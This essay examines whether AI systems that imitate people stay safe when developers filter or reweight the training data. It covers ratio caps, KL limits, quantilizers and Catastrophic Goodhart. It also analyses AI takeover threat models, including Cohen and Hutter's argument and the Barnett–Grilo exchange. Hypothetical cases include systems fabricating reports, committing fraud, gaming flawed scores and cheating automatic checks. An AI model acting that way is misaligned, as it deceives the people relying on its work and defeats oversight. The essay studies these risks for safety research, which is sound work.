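In the Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge converses by text with a hidden person and a hidden machine. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Can You Spot the Bot?* describes the 2025 version of a study that extended the idea to six tasks, including conversation, word association, captioning images and predicting where people look in a picture. The researchers collected 36,499 responses from 636 people and 37 AI models, and ran 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges and 10 AI judges. They measured whether the responses passed for human, regardless of whether they were correct.

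On word association, human judges identified the machine's responses 47% of the time, which is no better than guessing. A simple program trained to distinguish machine responses from human ones identified them 91% of the time. A full comparison also needs the rate at which each judge mislabeled human responses, because a judge that labeled every response as the machine's would catch all of the machine's responses. Still, the human judges' failure is weak evidence that the responses were typical, since the program found differences they missed.

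Tests of single responses also can't detect a lack of variety, which is common in language models' answers. Kang and colleagues used a score that compares whole collections of dialogue, so it is a better test of typicality. But if one person in 1,000 does something, a collection would need thousands of relevant cases to show that an imitator does it twice as often.

### When a system can't match people exactly

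The block-stacking robot that does best by failing every time comes from *Against mimicry*, an essay by Paul Christiano on Arbital. He considers a "copycat", an agent that predicts what its user would do and does it. He thinks the idea is better than it first looks. The copycat wouldn't scheme to take over the world unless its user would, and if the user is bad at a task, it can imitate the user working with AI helpers. His main objection is that machines can't match people exactly, and that nobody has a principled way to say which inexact copy is best.

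A commenter on *Just Imitate Humans?* replied that minimizing the KL divergence from the human policy to the imitator's does what we want. On this view, the imitator learns all the human behavior it can, and failures like the robot's come from too little data or poor approximation. This is a good answer when the system can copy the person, but it doesn't help the robot.

KL divergence has two directions. Training on recorded actions averages log(h/π) over what people do, which is infinite if people do something the system never does. If a robot can't stack blocks in three seconds as a person does, its penalty is infinite whether it stacks them slowly or always fails. If one in ten of its fast attempts works and the rest collapse, the penalty is lowest when it always tries to stack fast, so it fails 90% of the time even if slow stacking would always work. The other direction averages log(π/h)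 over what the system does, which rules out slow stacking because the person never does it.

Christiano first suggested falling back on maximization, for example by having the robot maximize a rater's score for how well it reproduces the intended behavior. He recognized that this brings back the problems that made imitation attractive. In Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, he proposed changing the person's behavior instead. A judge program tries to tell the person from the machine, and the machine tries to pass for the person. The person must always complete the task, but otherwise tries to pass for the machine. If the judge can identify the person by speed, the person slows down and takes ten seconds to stack the blocks. Slow stacking is then part of the human distribution, so the robot can copy it.

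The method works only if the person and the machine can do the task in ways that the judge program can't tell apart. A person who can only walk and a machine that can only crawl have no such way to cross a room. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* gives an example from a video game in which the person sometimes collects a star that the machine can't reach. The judge program learns that whoever collects a star is human. A machine that chases stars to look human may then score badly, even if it could have matched the person's score in other ways. The person can prevent this by not collecting stars.

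The same commenter in *Just Imitate Humans?* thought that this might combine the worst of both approaches, or at least do no better than imitation. It does take more human work, since the person has to understand what gives them away and may need AI assistants to do so. Its advantages are that a person still chooses every way of doing the task and that nothing in the procedure rewards the machine for results in the outside world. But the resulting system is typical only of a person deliberately acting in a way that a machine can copy.

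*Selective similarity metrics for imitation* (jessicat, 2016) instead suggests keeping the demonstrations and changing the score, so that similarity counts more on the aspects of behavior that matter most. For the robot, a score that counts collapsed piles and ignores time would rank slow stacking above failing. But someone has to decide that collapses matter and time doesn't, and how often people do each thing can't settle that question.

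### The reasonable person

Rane (2024) argues in *Position* that AI researchers should adopt a standard that already includes such judgments. American courts often ask what a reasonable person would have done in similar circumstances, and she proposes this as an explicit goal for AI behavior. The reasonable person differs from the average person, who in Rane's example may occasionally text while driving when a reasonable person wouldn't. If drivers texted on 5% of trips, an exact imitator would text on about 5% of its trips too.

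The legal standard has the advantage of separating what is common from what is acceptable. Among the thousand reports, the nine excellent honest ones and the fabricated one are all unusual, so a measure of typicality counts against a system that produces more of either kind. The legal standard treats them differently, because a reasonable person might well write an excellent report but wouldn't fabricate evidence.

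Learning from careless people also doesn't excuse a system's carelessness. In the 1837 English case *Vaughan v. Menlove*, a man built a haystack near his neighbor's property, and the haystack caught fire. He argued that he had used his own best judgment, but the court held him to the standard of a prudent person.

Courts can apply the standard without knowing what anyone secretly intended, which helps when a neural network's intentions are hard to define. In a 1907 case, an employee threatened to quit unless the company renewed his contract, and its president told him not to worry. The court held the company to a renewed contract because a reasonable listener would have understood one, whatever the president meant. More recently, a Canadian tribunal held an airline responsible for false information its chatbot gave customers.

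The drawback is that nobody can compute reasonableness from data on how people behave. Reasonableness is a standard that someone has to interpret in each case, like a ban on driving too fast in bad weather, whereas a speed limit of 25 miles per hour is a rule. Rane accepts that nobody could list every reasonable action in advance. Reasonable people can also disagree. In an 1864 case, a contract named a ship called *Peerless*, but two ships had that name. The court found both readings equally reasonable and refused to enforce the contract.

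Training a system on this standard requires people or programs to score its behavior. Scorers that can't tell a fabricated report from an honest one will call both reasonable, and training will favor fabrication, just as it does when the score measures excellence. The standard is also hard to apply at scale, because the legal test compares people in similar circumstances, and no person has ever given the same advice to a million people in a day. A mistake that a court would forgive in one tired pharmacist might be unreasonable in a system that makes it in every pharmacy at once.

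## How far do filtering and reweighting move an imitator toward rare behavior?

When a scorer can't detect fabrication, how much more common it becomes depends on how strictly the developer selects. For filtering, the increase has an exact upper limit.

### The ratio cap

Suppose a developer ranks everything people do in a situation by score and keeps the top fraction q. Call the kept set K. People's actions fall in K with probability q, so an imitator that learns perfectly from K alone has the distribution

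π(a) = h(a)/q for actions in K, and π(a) = 0 for all others.

Dividing by q makes the kept probabilities add up to 1. It also makes every kept action 1/q times as likely as it is among people. An event E, meaning any set of actions, may lie partly outside K, so

π(E) = h(E ∩ K)/q ≤ h(E)/q,

where E ∩ K is the part of E that survives the filter. This is a ratio cap, a limit k such that no action is more than k times as likely under the system as among humans. Here k is 1/q. The cap holds even if the score is useless, and it covers harmful acts that nobody thought of when choosing the score.

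Keeping the top 1% of the thousand reports leaves the ten that look excellent, one of which is fabricated. Fabrication rises from 0.1% to 10% of reports, a factor of 100, which is the most the cap allows. Excellent honest reports also become 100 times as common, rising from 0.9% to 90%. Keeping the top 10% makes both only ten times as common, giving 9% excellent honest reports and 1% fabricated ones.

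The effect of filtering more strictly than 1% depends on how the scorer ranks those ten reports. If it ranks them at random, the expected fabrication rate stays at 10%. But an author who invents evidence can invent whatever reads best, so the fabricated report may score slightly above the other nine. If it does, keeping the top 0.1% leaves only that report, and the system fabricates every time.

The cap is only an upper limit. Filtering makes rare acts more common if they score well and eliminates them if they score badly. If 50 of the 990 ordinary reports contain sums that don't add up, and the scorer gives those the lowest marks, keeping the top 95% removes all 50.

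A filtered system satisfies the support reading but is far from typical. If the filter keeps a fraction q of human behavior, the system's total variation distance from people is 1 − q, so at q = 1% the best possible judge identifies the source of a single output 99.5% of the time. Its KL divergence from people is log(1/q), or 4.6 nats at q = 1%, because every kept action has the same log ratio.

If a developer reweights the examples instead, giving each action a weight w(a), the system's distribution becomes h(a)w(a)/W, where W is the average weight over human behavior. The ratio of the system's rate to the human rate is then at most the largest weight divided by W, so a developer who limits the weights also limits the ratio. If the developer counts each excellent-looking report ten times, the ten reports count as 100 and the total rises to 1,090. Fabrication then makes up 10/1,090, or 0.9%,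 about nine times the human rate.

### Best-of-n sampling and exponential weights

Developers can also select outputs at the time of use through best-of-n sampling, in which the system produces n outputs and returns the one with the highest score. An output that outscores a share F of human outputs is returned if the other n − 1 draws all score lower, which happens with probability F^(n−1). Any of the n draws could be that output, so selection makes it n·F^(n−1) times as likely. This factor approaches n for the best outputs, so best-of-n has a ratio cap of n.

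With the thousand reports and n = 100, there is a 37% chance that none of the draws looks excellent and the customer gets an ordinary report. The customer gets an excellent honest report 57% of the time and a fabricated one 6% of the time.

Many papers gave the KL divergence of best-of-n as exactly log n − (n − 1)/n. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that this is only an upper bound. If there are two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate when every output is very unlikely, which is usually true of long texts. Beirami and colleagues also note that Meta used best-of-n to produce training examples for its Llama 2 model, so the method can also filter training data.

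Exponential weighting, the p = 1 setting in Han and colleagues' work, multiplies the human probability of each action by exp(r/β), where r is the action's score, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Beirami and colleagues explain that the resulting policy maximizes the average score minus β times the KL divergence from the human distribution. A smaller β means stronger selection. If the scores lie within a range of width R, no action becomes more than exp(R/β) times as likely as it was among humans. If scores can be arbitrarily high, there is no such limit.

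Suppose human scores r follow a normal distribution with variance s². Reweighting by exp(r/β) gives another normal distribution with the same variance and a mean that is higher by s²/β. The KL divergence between the two distributions is s²/(2β²). The table compares the methods for scores with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with β = 1/3.

| Method | Ratio cap | KL divergence | Average score | Outputs scoring above 5 |
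|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact imitation | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 in 3.5 million |
| Keep the top 1% | 100 | 4.6 | 2.7 | 1 in 35,000 |
| Best of 100 | 100 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 1 in 35,000 |
| Exponential weighting | none | 4.5 | 3.0 | 1 in 44 |

Exponential weighting gets a higher average score than filtering for about the same KL divergence, partly by making the most extreme outputs 79,000 times as common. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the highest scores reflect real quality.

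Some measures of distance fall between KL divergence and the ratio cap. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives bounds for best-of-n on the Rényi divergences, a family that counts large ratios more heavily as a parameter α increases. For n = 100, the bound is 3.6 at α = 1, which is KL divergence, and 3.9 at α = 2, and it approaches 4.6, the logarithm of the ratio cap of 100, as α grows without limit. The paper also bounds the reverse KL divergence, which is averaged over what people do, at n − 1 − log n, or about 94. For filtering, the reverse divergence is infinite because the system never does most of what people do.

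### Why a KL limit guarantees less

A ratio cap of k implies a KL divergence of at most log k, but a KL limit doesn't imply any ratio cap. If people commit an act once in a million times and a filter keeps the top 1%, the ratio cap is 100, so the system commits the act at most 0.01% of the time.

Now suppose the developer only knows that the KL divergence is at most 4.6, the figure for that same filter. Let p be the system's probability of the event E. Sorting all actions into "E" and "not E" can only reduce the KL divergence, so

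KL ≥ p log(p/h(E)) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − h(E))).

The right-hand side is at least p log(1/h(E)) − log 2, because the uncertainty about a yes-or-no event is never more than log 2. Therefore

p ≤ (KL + log 2)/log(1/h(E)).

With these numbers the bound is (4.6 + 0.69)/13.8, or about 38%. A real system can come close to this bound. If it commits the act 38% of the time and otherwise behaves exactly like people, its KL divergence is about 4.6, even though it commits the act 380,000 times as often as people do.

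The difference arises because KL divergence averages the logarithms of the ratios. An act that becomes 100,000 times as common contributes only log 100,000, or about 11.5, weighted by how often the system commits the act.

A KL limit can be strict enough to prevent this, but it then leaves little room for improvement. Keeping the one-in-a-million act below 1% requires a limit of about 0.08, which lets a developer discard only the worst 8% of examples. A ratio cap of 10,000 gives the same protection and lets the developer filter down to the best 0.01%.

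### Filtering steps, whole sequences or people

Suppose a task takes 20 steps and the developer keeps the top 10% of actions at each step. Every kept action becomes ten times as likely, so a sequence of 20 kept actions can become 10^20 times as likely as it is among people. If the developer instead keeps the top 10% of whole trajectories, no sequence becomes more than ten times as likely.

This compounding is the reason to filter individual steps rather than whole attempts. In the corridor where 10% of people turn the right way at each of ten junctions, a system that keeps the top 10% of turns at each junction gets through every time. Keeping the top 10% of whole attempts only raises its chance from one in ten billion to one in a billion.

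The same calculation applies to harm. Suppose a fraud takes 20 small steps, and a clerk would take each step one time in ten. If these choices are independent, a clerk takes all 20 once in 10^20 tries. If the fraudulent choices are also the top-scoring 10% at each step, a system that learns only from that 10% commits the fraud every time, even though no step is rarer than one in ten. To keep the overall cap at 10, the developer could discard at most about the worst 11% of actions at each step, since 0.89^20 is about 0.1.

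Step filtering is an established technique in offline reinforcement learning. One version estimates the long-run value of each recorded action, drops actions that fall below a chosen quantile for their situation, and imitates the rest. A higher quantile allows a larger improvement, but it leaves fewer examples and relies more on value estimates that may be wrong.

A developer can also filter people, for example by keeping everything done by the 10% of demonstrators with the best average scores. This again can make a behavior at most 10 times as common. The limit applies to whole careers as well as single acts, because the system learns complete patterns of behavior. If it keeps two clerks' patterns separate, it can't combine one's habit of changing bank details with the other's habit of paying without a phone call.

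Filtering people can add more fabrication when a few of them do all the fabricating than when everyone fabricates occasionally. If one writer in 1,000 always fabricates and the other 999 never do, keeping the ten writers with the most impressive reports could raise the rate to 10%. If all 1,000 writers fabricate one report in a thousand, the ten selected fabricate about as often as anyone else, apart from chance differences in their records. Filtering individual reports raises the rate to 10% in both populations. When everyone has the same rare lapses, filtering people therefore adds less fabrication than filtering reports, but it can't remove those lapses.

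### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), turned the ratio cap into a design for safer AI. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes her quantilizer, which ranks the actions in some distribution by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q. The distribution might be the actions people would take, weighted by likelihood. In that case, q = 1 is plain imitation, and as q approaches 0, the quantilizer becomes a system that always takes the highest-scoring action that anyone would take.

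The main result is a guarantee about costs that the score leaves out. Let c(a) be the hidden cost of action a, which may be any number from zero up. Since π(a) ≤ h(a)/q for every action,

average of c under the system ≤ (average of c among people)/q.

A system that picks from the top 10% of people's outputs does at most ten times as much harm, on average, as the people it imitates, and one that picks from the top 1% does at most 100 times as much. These limits hold even if nobody knows how much harm each output does. Suppose one report in 1,000 is fabricated, each fabrication does $100,000 of harm, and the other reports do none. People's reports then do $100 of harm on average. If all the fabrications are in the top 1%, a system that picks from that 1% does $10,000 of harm per report, which is the limit.

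Quantilizing also gets the highest expected score for a given cap. Under a cap of 1/q, no action a can have a probability above h(a)/q. The best policy gives the highest-scoring action its full allowance, then the next one, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. This policy is a quantilizer, because the probabilities reach 1 once the chosen actions make up a fraction q of human behavior.

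Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, contrasts this with systems that maximize a weighted sum of score and resemblance to people. Such a system tends to settle on one action. If people take that action once in 10,000 times, the system takes it 10,000 times as often as they do, and that action may cause all the hidden harm. If people never take the action, the average harm they cause doesn't limit the harm the system can cause.

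How strict the filter should be depends on how its gains compare with its hidden costs. Suppose customers value an ordinary report at $1,000 and an excellent-looking one at $5,000. Keeping the top 1% raises the average value from $1,040 to $5,000 and the fabrication rate by 9.9 percentage points, so the filter is worth using only if a fabricated report does less than $40,000 of harm. If the harm is $100,000, the filtered system is worth −$5,000 per report, and the plain imitator is worth $940. Keeping less than the top 1% adds no value in this example, because all the kept reports already look excellent, and it raises the worst-case harm further.

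MIRI also discussed the objection that a system designed to accept a good enough result might build another system that maximizes. A quantilizer should rarely do this if handing the task to a maximizer is very unlikely under its trusted distribution. This answer is weaker for recent human data, since people now routinely delegate work to AI agents.

#### When the guarantee fails

The cost guarantee assumes that actions may be much worse than their scores suggest but not much better. Suppose the pharmacist's calls to doctors prevent an average of $30 of harm per prescription, and her carelessness causes $30. These hidden effects cancel out, so she appears to have no hidden cost. If the score rewards speed, keeping only her fastest 10% of prescriptions discards the calls and can raise the average harm from carelessness to $300 per prescription.

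Carey shows that when an action's hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or arbitrarily bad, only plain imitation has a guarantee, and quantilizers have none. If actions can be much better than they score but only slightly worse, either imitation or outright maximization has a better guarantee than quantilizing. The forum post *when to use quantilization* argues that fully general autonomous work falls into the first case, because actions have complex long-run effects. On this view, quantilizing suits narrower tasks, where the developer needs performance only slightly better than people's and the demonstrations include people's important unstated habits.

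The guarantee also covers only one decision at a time, and MIRI notes that quantilizers do badly in repeated games. Suppose each of 100 traders independently sells a stock on 1% of days. All 100 sell on the same day with probability 10^-200. If selling scores best and 100 copies of a system each pick from the top 1% of actions, they all sell at once. Each copy stays within its cap of 100, but a simultaneous sale is 10^200 times as likely as it is among people. The cap on each copy therefore doesn't limit harm that comes from a market crash rather than from individual sales.

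#### Tests on games

Carey tested the idea on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed scores. In one, a car had to reach a finish line, but the score rewarded it for being far to the right. In another, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward, but the score rewarded it for leaning forward. The third was a pinball game in which trapping the ball between two bumpers earned unintended points. The demonstrations were 901, 3,835 and 380 human recordings, respectively. The quantilizers imitated only the recordings that scored highest on the flawed measure.

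Systems that simply maximized the flawed score did badly on the true goal in all three tasks, and the quantilizers beat them. On the hopping task, keeping the top 1% of recordings also improved substantially on plain imitation, while milder filters helped little. On the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation. Pinball was the only task for which the theory gave a guarantee.

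These results are weak evidence about the ratio cap. The top 1% of the hopping recordings is only about 38 attempts, and the system trained on them used the average of its predicted joint movements instead of sampling one. As with the car that averages its steering angle, that average may be a movement that no demonstrator made.

### Does more capability always mean more danger?

*Quantilizers and Generative Models*, another forum post, describes how a developer might build a quantilizer from a language model. The developer asks the model to write as a good person who wants to accomplish some task, draws about 1/q samples, and returns the best one. With a single sample, the system is about as capable as a random good person. It is very unlikely to take over the world or to solve quantum chemistry, because both are rare in the distribution it samples from.

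The post argues that the best of many samples might come from a biologist more capable than any alive today, or from a good biologist on the best day of her life. It might also come from a deceptive AI pretending to be a good biologist, since the model has learned about such characters too. Drawing more samples makes both outcomes more likely, so the post concludes that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the underlying model to the extent that it is more powerful.

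Prompting is a further filter, because asking for an "extremely capable" person restricts the model to text that fits that description. If one writer in 10,000 fits, the prompt alone can make an act 10,000 times as likely. Picking the top 1% of the answers as well can make it a million times as likely.

The post's other objection is the amount of computation required. Picking the best of 100 samples narrows the possibilities by a factor of 100, or 6.6 bits, where each bit halves the possibilities. Each further bit doubles the number of samples needed, so 20 bits take about a million samples. The post suggests that a developer would probably do better to train a larger model.

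The argument about danger is right that the guarantee always weakens as q falls, but the actual danger depends on how common harmful outputs are relative to successes among the outputs that score best. If a system succeeds at a hard problem once in a million tries, a developer has to keep only about the top one in a million outputs to get a success reliably. Dangerous outputs that score equally well and occur once in a billion tries would then make up about 0.1% of the results, or about 9% if they occur once in ten million tries. If the scorer reliably gives dangerous outputs low scores, filtering removes them.

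Among the replies that disagreed with the post, one said that quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems that maximize freely, not safer than the imitators they start from, and that quantilizers suit tasks that need little filtering. It considered an unsafe starting distribution a bigger problem than the statistical tradeoff. If the developer starts from a model of people, the cap applies to the model's probabilities, whether or not they match the human ones. The reply also suggested training a second model on the filtered outputs, so that the sampling wouldn't have to be repeated every time. How to do such training well isn't settled, and a comment on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organization, calls training a quantilizer an open problem.

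Another reply proposed retraining in rounds. The developer would add the system's good work to the training data, so the standard of ordinary work would gradually rise. The hope was that a gradual path from average human performance might never switch abruptly to something inhuman. This did little to reassure the post's author, since a continuous path could still lead from an average person to a very dangerous system. The limit on how much more likely a behavior can become also multiplies across rounds. If each round keeps the top 10% of the previous round's output, one round can make a behavior at most 10 times more likely, but five rounds can make it up to 100,000 times more likely.

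A further reply held that the cost guarantee disappears unless the hidden cost of each action has an upper limit. The theorem requires only that the average cost among people is finite. But the worry is sound in practice, because that average may be impossible to measure. An act that people commit once in a billion actions and that does $10 trillion of damage adds $10,000 to the average cost per action, and a record of a million actions would almost certainly not include it.

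### Scores with extreme errors

Rare, enormous costs matter even more under a KL limit. The corresponding guarantee for any hidden cost c is

average of c under the system ≤ KL + log(average of e^c among people).

Because the cost appears in an exponent, a single rare disaster can make this guarantee useless. An act with a cost of 50 that people commit once in a million times adds only 0.00005 to their average cost, so a ratio cap of 100 limits the system's average cost from it to 0.005. The same act raises the average of e^c to about 5 × 10^15, so a KL limit of 4.6 guarantees only that the average cost is below about 41. A comment on *soft optimization makes the value target bigger* makes the general point that a KL penalty is also the best defense against a worst case, but a different one, where errors become exponentially less likely as they grow.

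Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, analyzed what happens when errors don't behave this way. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They split a score into true quality plus an error and ask how much quality a system gains by raising the score. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value falls more slowly than any exponential as that value rises. Financial returns are a standard example.

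Suppose the score overstates the quality of a human output by more than t with probability 1/t², so errors above a million occur once in a trillion human outputs. A system that makes such errors once in 10,000 outputs, and otherwise behaves like people, raises its average score by about 200, but its KL divergence from human behavior is only 0.0017. Choosing larger and rarer errors keeps the gain and brings the divergence as close to zero as the developer likes, while true quality need not improve at all. A ratio cap of 100, which limits each output to 100 times its human probability, would hold errors above a million to one in ten billion outputs and the gain to about 0.0002.

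KL divergence measures how often a system makes such an error, not how large the error is. Kwa and colleagues therefore suspect that a system that already scores high under a fixed KL limit would gain most by making its rare exploits more extreme and letting the quality of its other outputs fall.

Filtering depends only on how outputs rank, so an error of a million has no more effect than one just large enough to put an output at the top. But filtering still favors outputs whose scores are inflated by error. If quality follows a standard normal distribution and errors exceed t with probability 1/t², a score of 10 is almost certainly due to error, because a true quality that high occurs less than once in 10^23 outputs, while an error that large occurs once in 100. Kwa and colleagues prove that in such cases, as the threshold rises, the average quality of the kept outputs falls back to that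 of unfiltered ones. Discarding the highest scores as well is a partial remedy. Keeping the 85th to 95th percentiles, like keeping the top 10%, makes any output at most 10 times as likely, but it avoids the most extreme scores.

Kwa and colleagues prove that stricter selection keeps improving true quality if quality has no upper limit and errors are independent of quality and light-tailed, meaning that large ones become rare fast enough. Independence is a strong assumption, though. Suppose quality follows a standard normal distribution, and the score is exact except for outputs within one standard deviation of average, where it has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2. About one output in a billion has true quality above 6, while about one in 800 is a middling output that scores above 6 by error. A strict filter then selects mostly middling outputs, even though the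 errors are light-tailed.

To test which case applied in practice, they examined two open reward models, the larger with 7 billion parameters. The scores of 16,000 responses from a chat model looked roughly normally distributed, and so did the smaller model's scores for 30,000 random strings. The larger model's scores for random strings were ambiguous. They also searched for strings with extreme scores. Using the best one 1% of the time would have produced a KL divergence of about 13 and raised the average score by only about 0.02. Both models were small by current standards, and the search covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10^2000 possible strings.

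Light-tailed scores don't fully explain earlier experiments, in which true quality eventually fell as training pushed harder on a learned score. Kwa and colleagues attribute this fall to errors that depend on quality, and conclude that KL penalties alone can't explain why training on learned rewards has worked. Dai and colleagues later found that their reward model was much less accurate on unfamiliar text, which fits Kwa and colleagues' explanation.

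Rewards from automatic checks avoid extreme errors because an answer either passes or fails. Strong training on such a reward approaches a filter that keeps only the passing answers, which multiplies the frequency of any answer by at most 1 divided by the pass rate. If a model passes a problem once in 1,000 tries, training can make a way of cheating the check up to 1,000 times as common.

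## Which reading do the safety arguments need?

Training can make a behavior 1,000 times as common, and whether that matters depends on why people expected the imitator to be safe. Some of their reasons hold however strictly a developer filters, but others hold only while behaviors that are rare in people stay about as rare in the system.

### Total control and extinction

Cohen and Hutter's argument in *AI Magazine* (November 2025) has three premises: no human has ever gained total control over humanity, very few people who gained it would accept human extinction, and an advanced imitator will probably imitate people well. They conclude that such an imitator would very probably not take control and then cause or allow extinction.

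Premise 1 is based on what nobody has observed, so it fits the version of the support reading that counts only recorded behavior. Filtering can't weaken the premise, because selecting among human actions never adds an action that no human took.

Premise 2 allows exceptions, so it offers protection only if the system accepts extinction about as rarely as people do. The support reading doesn't require that.

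On the support reading, the whole argument depends on premise 1 and requires the chance of a human takeover to be exactly zero, but the record shows only that none has happened. On the typicality reading, either premise would be enough. Extinction by this route requires both a takeover and a ruler who accepts the end of humanity, so it can't be more common than the rarer of the two.

Cohen and Hutter also answer an objection from the AI researcher David Krueger that is relevant to filtering. Krueger suggested that "do this as well as possible" is a simpler rule than "do this as a person would", so an imitator may learn the simpler rule wherever people's actions fit both. The best way to do almost anything might include first taking control of everything to ensure success. Cohen and Hutter reply that a model has to fit all its data, including the many situations in which people plainly don't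 take the best action. They also doubt that anyone could assemble a dataset of only optimal actions, because people can't recognize them.

Filtering weakens both replies. A developer could use Stockfish to keep only the nearly optimal chess moves in the data, and "play the best move" would then fit at least as well as "play like a person". Filtering doesn't weaken another of their replies. People may agonize for hours over the wording of a paper or manufacture ever smaller chips, but nobody has ever taken over the world just to make sure of a result, so filtering can't select an example of it.

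Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, argued that a system able to simulate human planning must contain a planner. Cohen and Hutter answer that human planning is a bit lazy and comes nowhere near using every available resource. This is a claim about typical planning, and a developer who keeps only the plans with the best results may discard the lazy ones first. They also answer that a planner inside the system only computes a plan, and nothing makes the system carry it out. That answer doesn't depend on which plans the developer keeps.

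### Unable or unwilling?

Vasco Grilo posted Cohen and Hutter's paper on the Effective Altruism Forum in April 2024. Another member, Matthew Barnett, agreed with its conclusion but objected to premise 1. He argued that nobody has taken control of humanity because nobody has been able to, so history contains no evidence about what people would do if they could.

His point is clearer with the probability split in two:

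P(takeover) = P(able) × P(takes over, if able).

If people have never been able to do something harmful, they would not have done it whatever their inclinations. We therefore can't estimate from history how likely they would be to do it if they could. An imitator with human inclinations and greater abilities would be more likely to be able to do it.

Grilo replied that few people seek the abilities that lead to such control, because extra wealth matters less the more someone has. A person who received $10 million would rather invest it in index funds than gamble on reaching $10 trillion. He also argued that people gain power gradually, so a good imitator would treat a sudden rise as out of character.

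Barnett accepted that an imitator would probably share people's reluctance to take very large risks. But he thought many people would want $10 trillion without others' broad consent if they could get it and spend it freely, and he would be surprised if fewer than 10% did. He also attributed the gradual pace to people's abilities.

Barnett has the stronger argument in this part of the exchange. Index funds are a sensible choice for someone who would probably lose the gamble, and choosing them is weak evidence of what the same person would do with a safe route to the $10 trillion. The gradual pace of a human rise to power also offers little protection if the machine is fast. An imitator that copied people's steps exactly but ran 100 times as fast would need less than four months for a rise to power that takes a person 30 years.

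Grilo and Barnett disagreed less about premise 2. Grilo was confident that the vast majority of people wouldn't want extinction, partly because people seek power to win praise, and extinction would leave nobody to praise them. Barnett was fairly confident too, but pointed out that this is an extrapolation to a situation nobody has been in.

Filtering the training data changes both cases. Grilo's reply describes typical people, but a developer who wants a system to run companies might train it on the richest 1% of founders. That filter removes most of the people who made $10 million and stopped. If the founders who never stop are more willing to take power without consent, the filter also selects for that willingness.

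If 10% of people would take control given the opportunity (Barnett's figure), and one in 1,000 of those people would accept extinction, an exact imitator with that opportunity would take control 10% of the time and accept extinction 0.01% of the time overall. Keeping only the top 1% of behavior could raise these figures to 100% and 1%. These are the worst cases that the ratio cap allows, and they arise only if the score favors the people who would do these things.

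Grilo also expected many imitators to exist at once, which would make it hard for any one of them to dominate the rest. This argument depends on competition and works on either reading. It is weaker if every developer filters by similar scores, because the competitors may then share the same ambitions.

Cohen and Hutter want regulators to treat imitators differently from long-term planning agents, which developers train to be as competent as possible rather than as human-like as possible. A filtered imitator falls between the two, because its examples come from people but its developer chose them for competence. A law that exempted imitators would need to state how much of this selection it allows.

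### The capability ceiling

Barnett thinks imitators are safe because they won't have godlike powers. The implied argument is that people can't overpower the rest of humanity and an imitator does only what people can do, so an imitator can't overpower humanity either.

This argument needs the support reading, limited to what some person could do on purpose, so that lucky guesses don't count. The typicality reading also works and sets a lower ceiling, because the system then performs like ordinary people rather than the best ones. Filtering raises the system from the ordinary level toward the best human level, but for any single act the system goes no further unless the filter rewards luck.

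Cohen and Hutter use this kind of ceiling to argue against a scenario by the writer Gwern Branwen, in which a text imitator comes to believe that it is inside a story about a superintelligent AI and acts out the plot. They reply that human authors can describe a character taking over a fictional world but can't write a plan that would work in the real one. Even if a novelist's document were connected to the internet, the character wouldn't take over anything.

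An AI that imitates people can exceed the ceiling by luck if a program can check its results. A single guess at a six-digit code succeeds one time in a million, but a developer who draws a few million guesses and keeps those that open the lock has a system that produces the right code. The same method would find a working takeover plan if a program could tell one from a plan that merely sounds convincing, but no program can. The ceiling is therefore firmer for plans that nobody can test than for software attacks, where the attacker finds out at once whether the attack worked.

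Combining skills can also undermine a safety argument based on human limits. Suppose a large fraud requires an expert accountant, an expert programmer and an expert lawyer, and one person in 100 is good enough at each job. If the skills are independent, one person in a million has all three. A system trained on the best 1% of work in each field has all three every time, although a person could do each piece of its work. Combining different people's actions has the same effect. A human fraudster would usually need accomplices, who can refuse or go to the police, but such a system could take every step itself.

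Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* (2023) proposes systems that reason as people do, so that developers can predict the systems' capabilities and keep them within the human range. Developers currently can't tell when a harmless system is about to become dangerous, and Conjecture expects this limit to remove that problem. Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023) describes libraries of human-level components, each for a specific task, with people supervising the whole. Conjecture accepts that the result would be weaker than a superintelligence and presents this as the purpose of the design.

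Barnett called relying on AI's weakness an unsound strategy in the long run, since countless proposals could make AI safe by limiting what it can do. Conjecture's answer is to use the limited systems to speed up research on controlling stronger ones. But Conjecture hopes for a vast acceleration, which human-level components could produce only by working faster than people or in larger numbers. A limit on each component's ability doesn't limit what thousands of them can do together, just as a company can build an airliner that none of its employees could build alone.

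### Predictability and oversight

Conjecture's proposal also relies on people's long experience with one another. Laws, audits and insurance depend on the people they apply to having human abilities and weaknesses, including emotional and cultural constraints and a wish to stay alive. Conjecture argues that existing institutions can handle a system that fails as people do. Its test is that a developer should be able to replace the people in any arrangement with the emulations without drastically changing how the arrangement works.

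Conjecture claims that people know the conditions under which human thinking works tolerably well, or at least fails within acceptable limits. It doesn't claim that people are inherently safe.

The argument needs the typicality reading, because whether institutions work depends on how often people fail. Imagine a firm with 1,000 clerks, of whom one on average steals in any given year, and auditors who can investigate five thefts a year. If the clerks act independently, the firm will have more than five thefts in a year about once every 1,700 years. On the support reading, an AI that replaced the clerks could steal at every desk and still count as human-bounded. If a filter made theft 100 times as common, the auditors would face about 100 cases a year.

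Matching the average rate isn't enough. Suppose the replacement imitates the clerks perfectly, but all 1,000 copies adopt the same personality in any given year. The average is still one theft a year, but 1,000 thefts now happen together in one year out of 1,000. A firm that swapped one clerk for one copy would notice nothing wrong, so the swap test has to cover the whole office at once.

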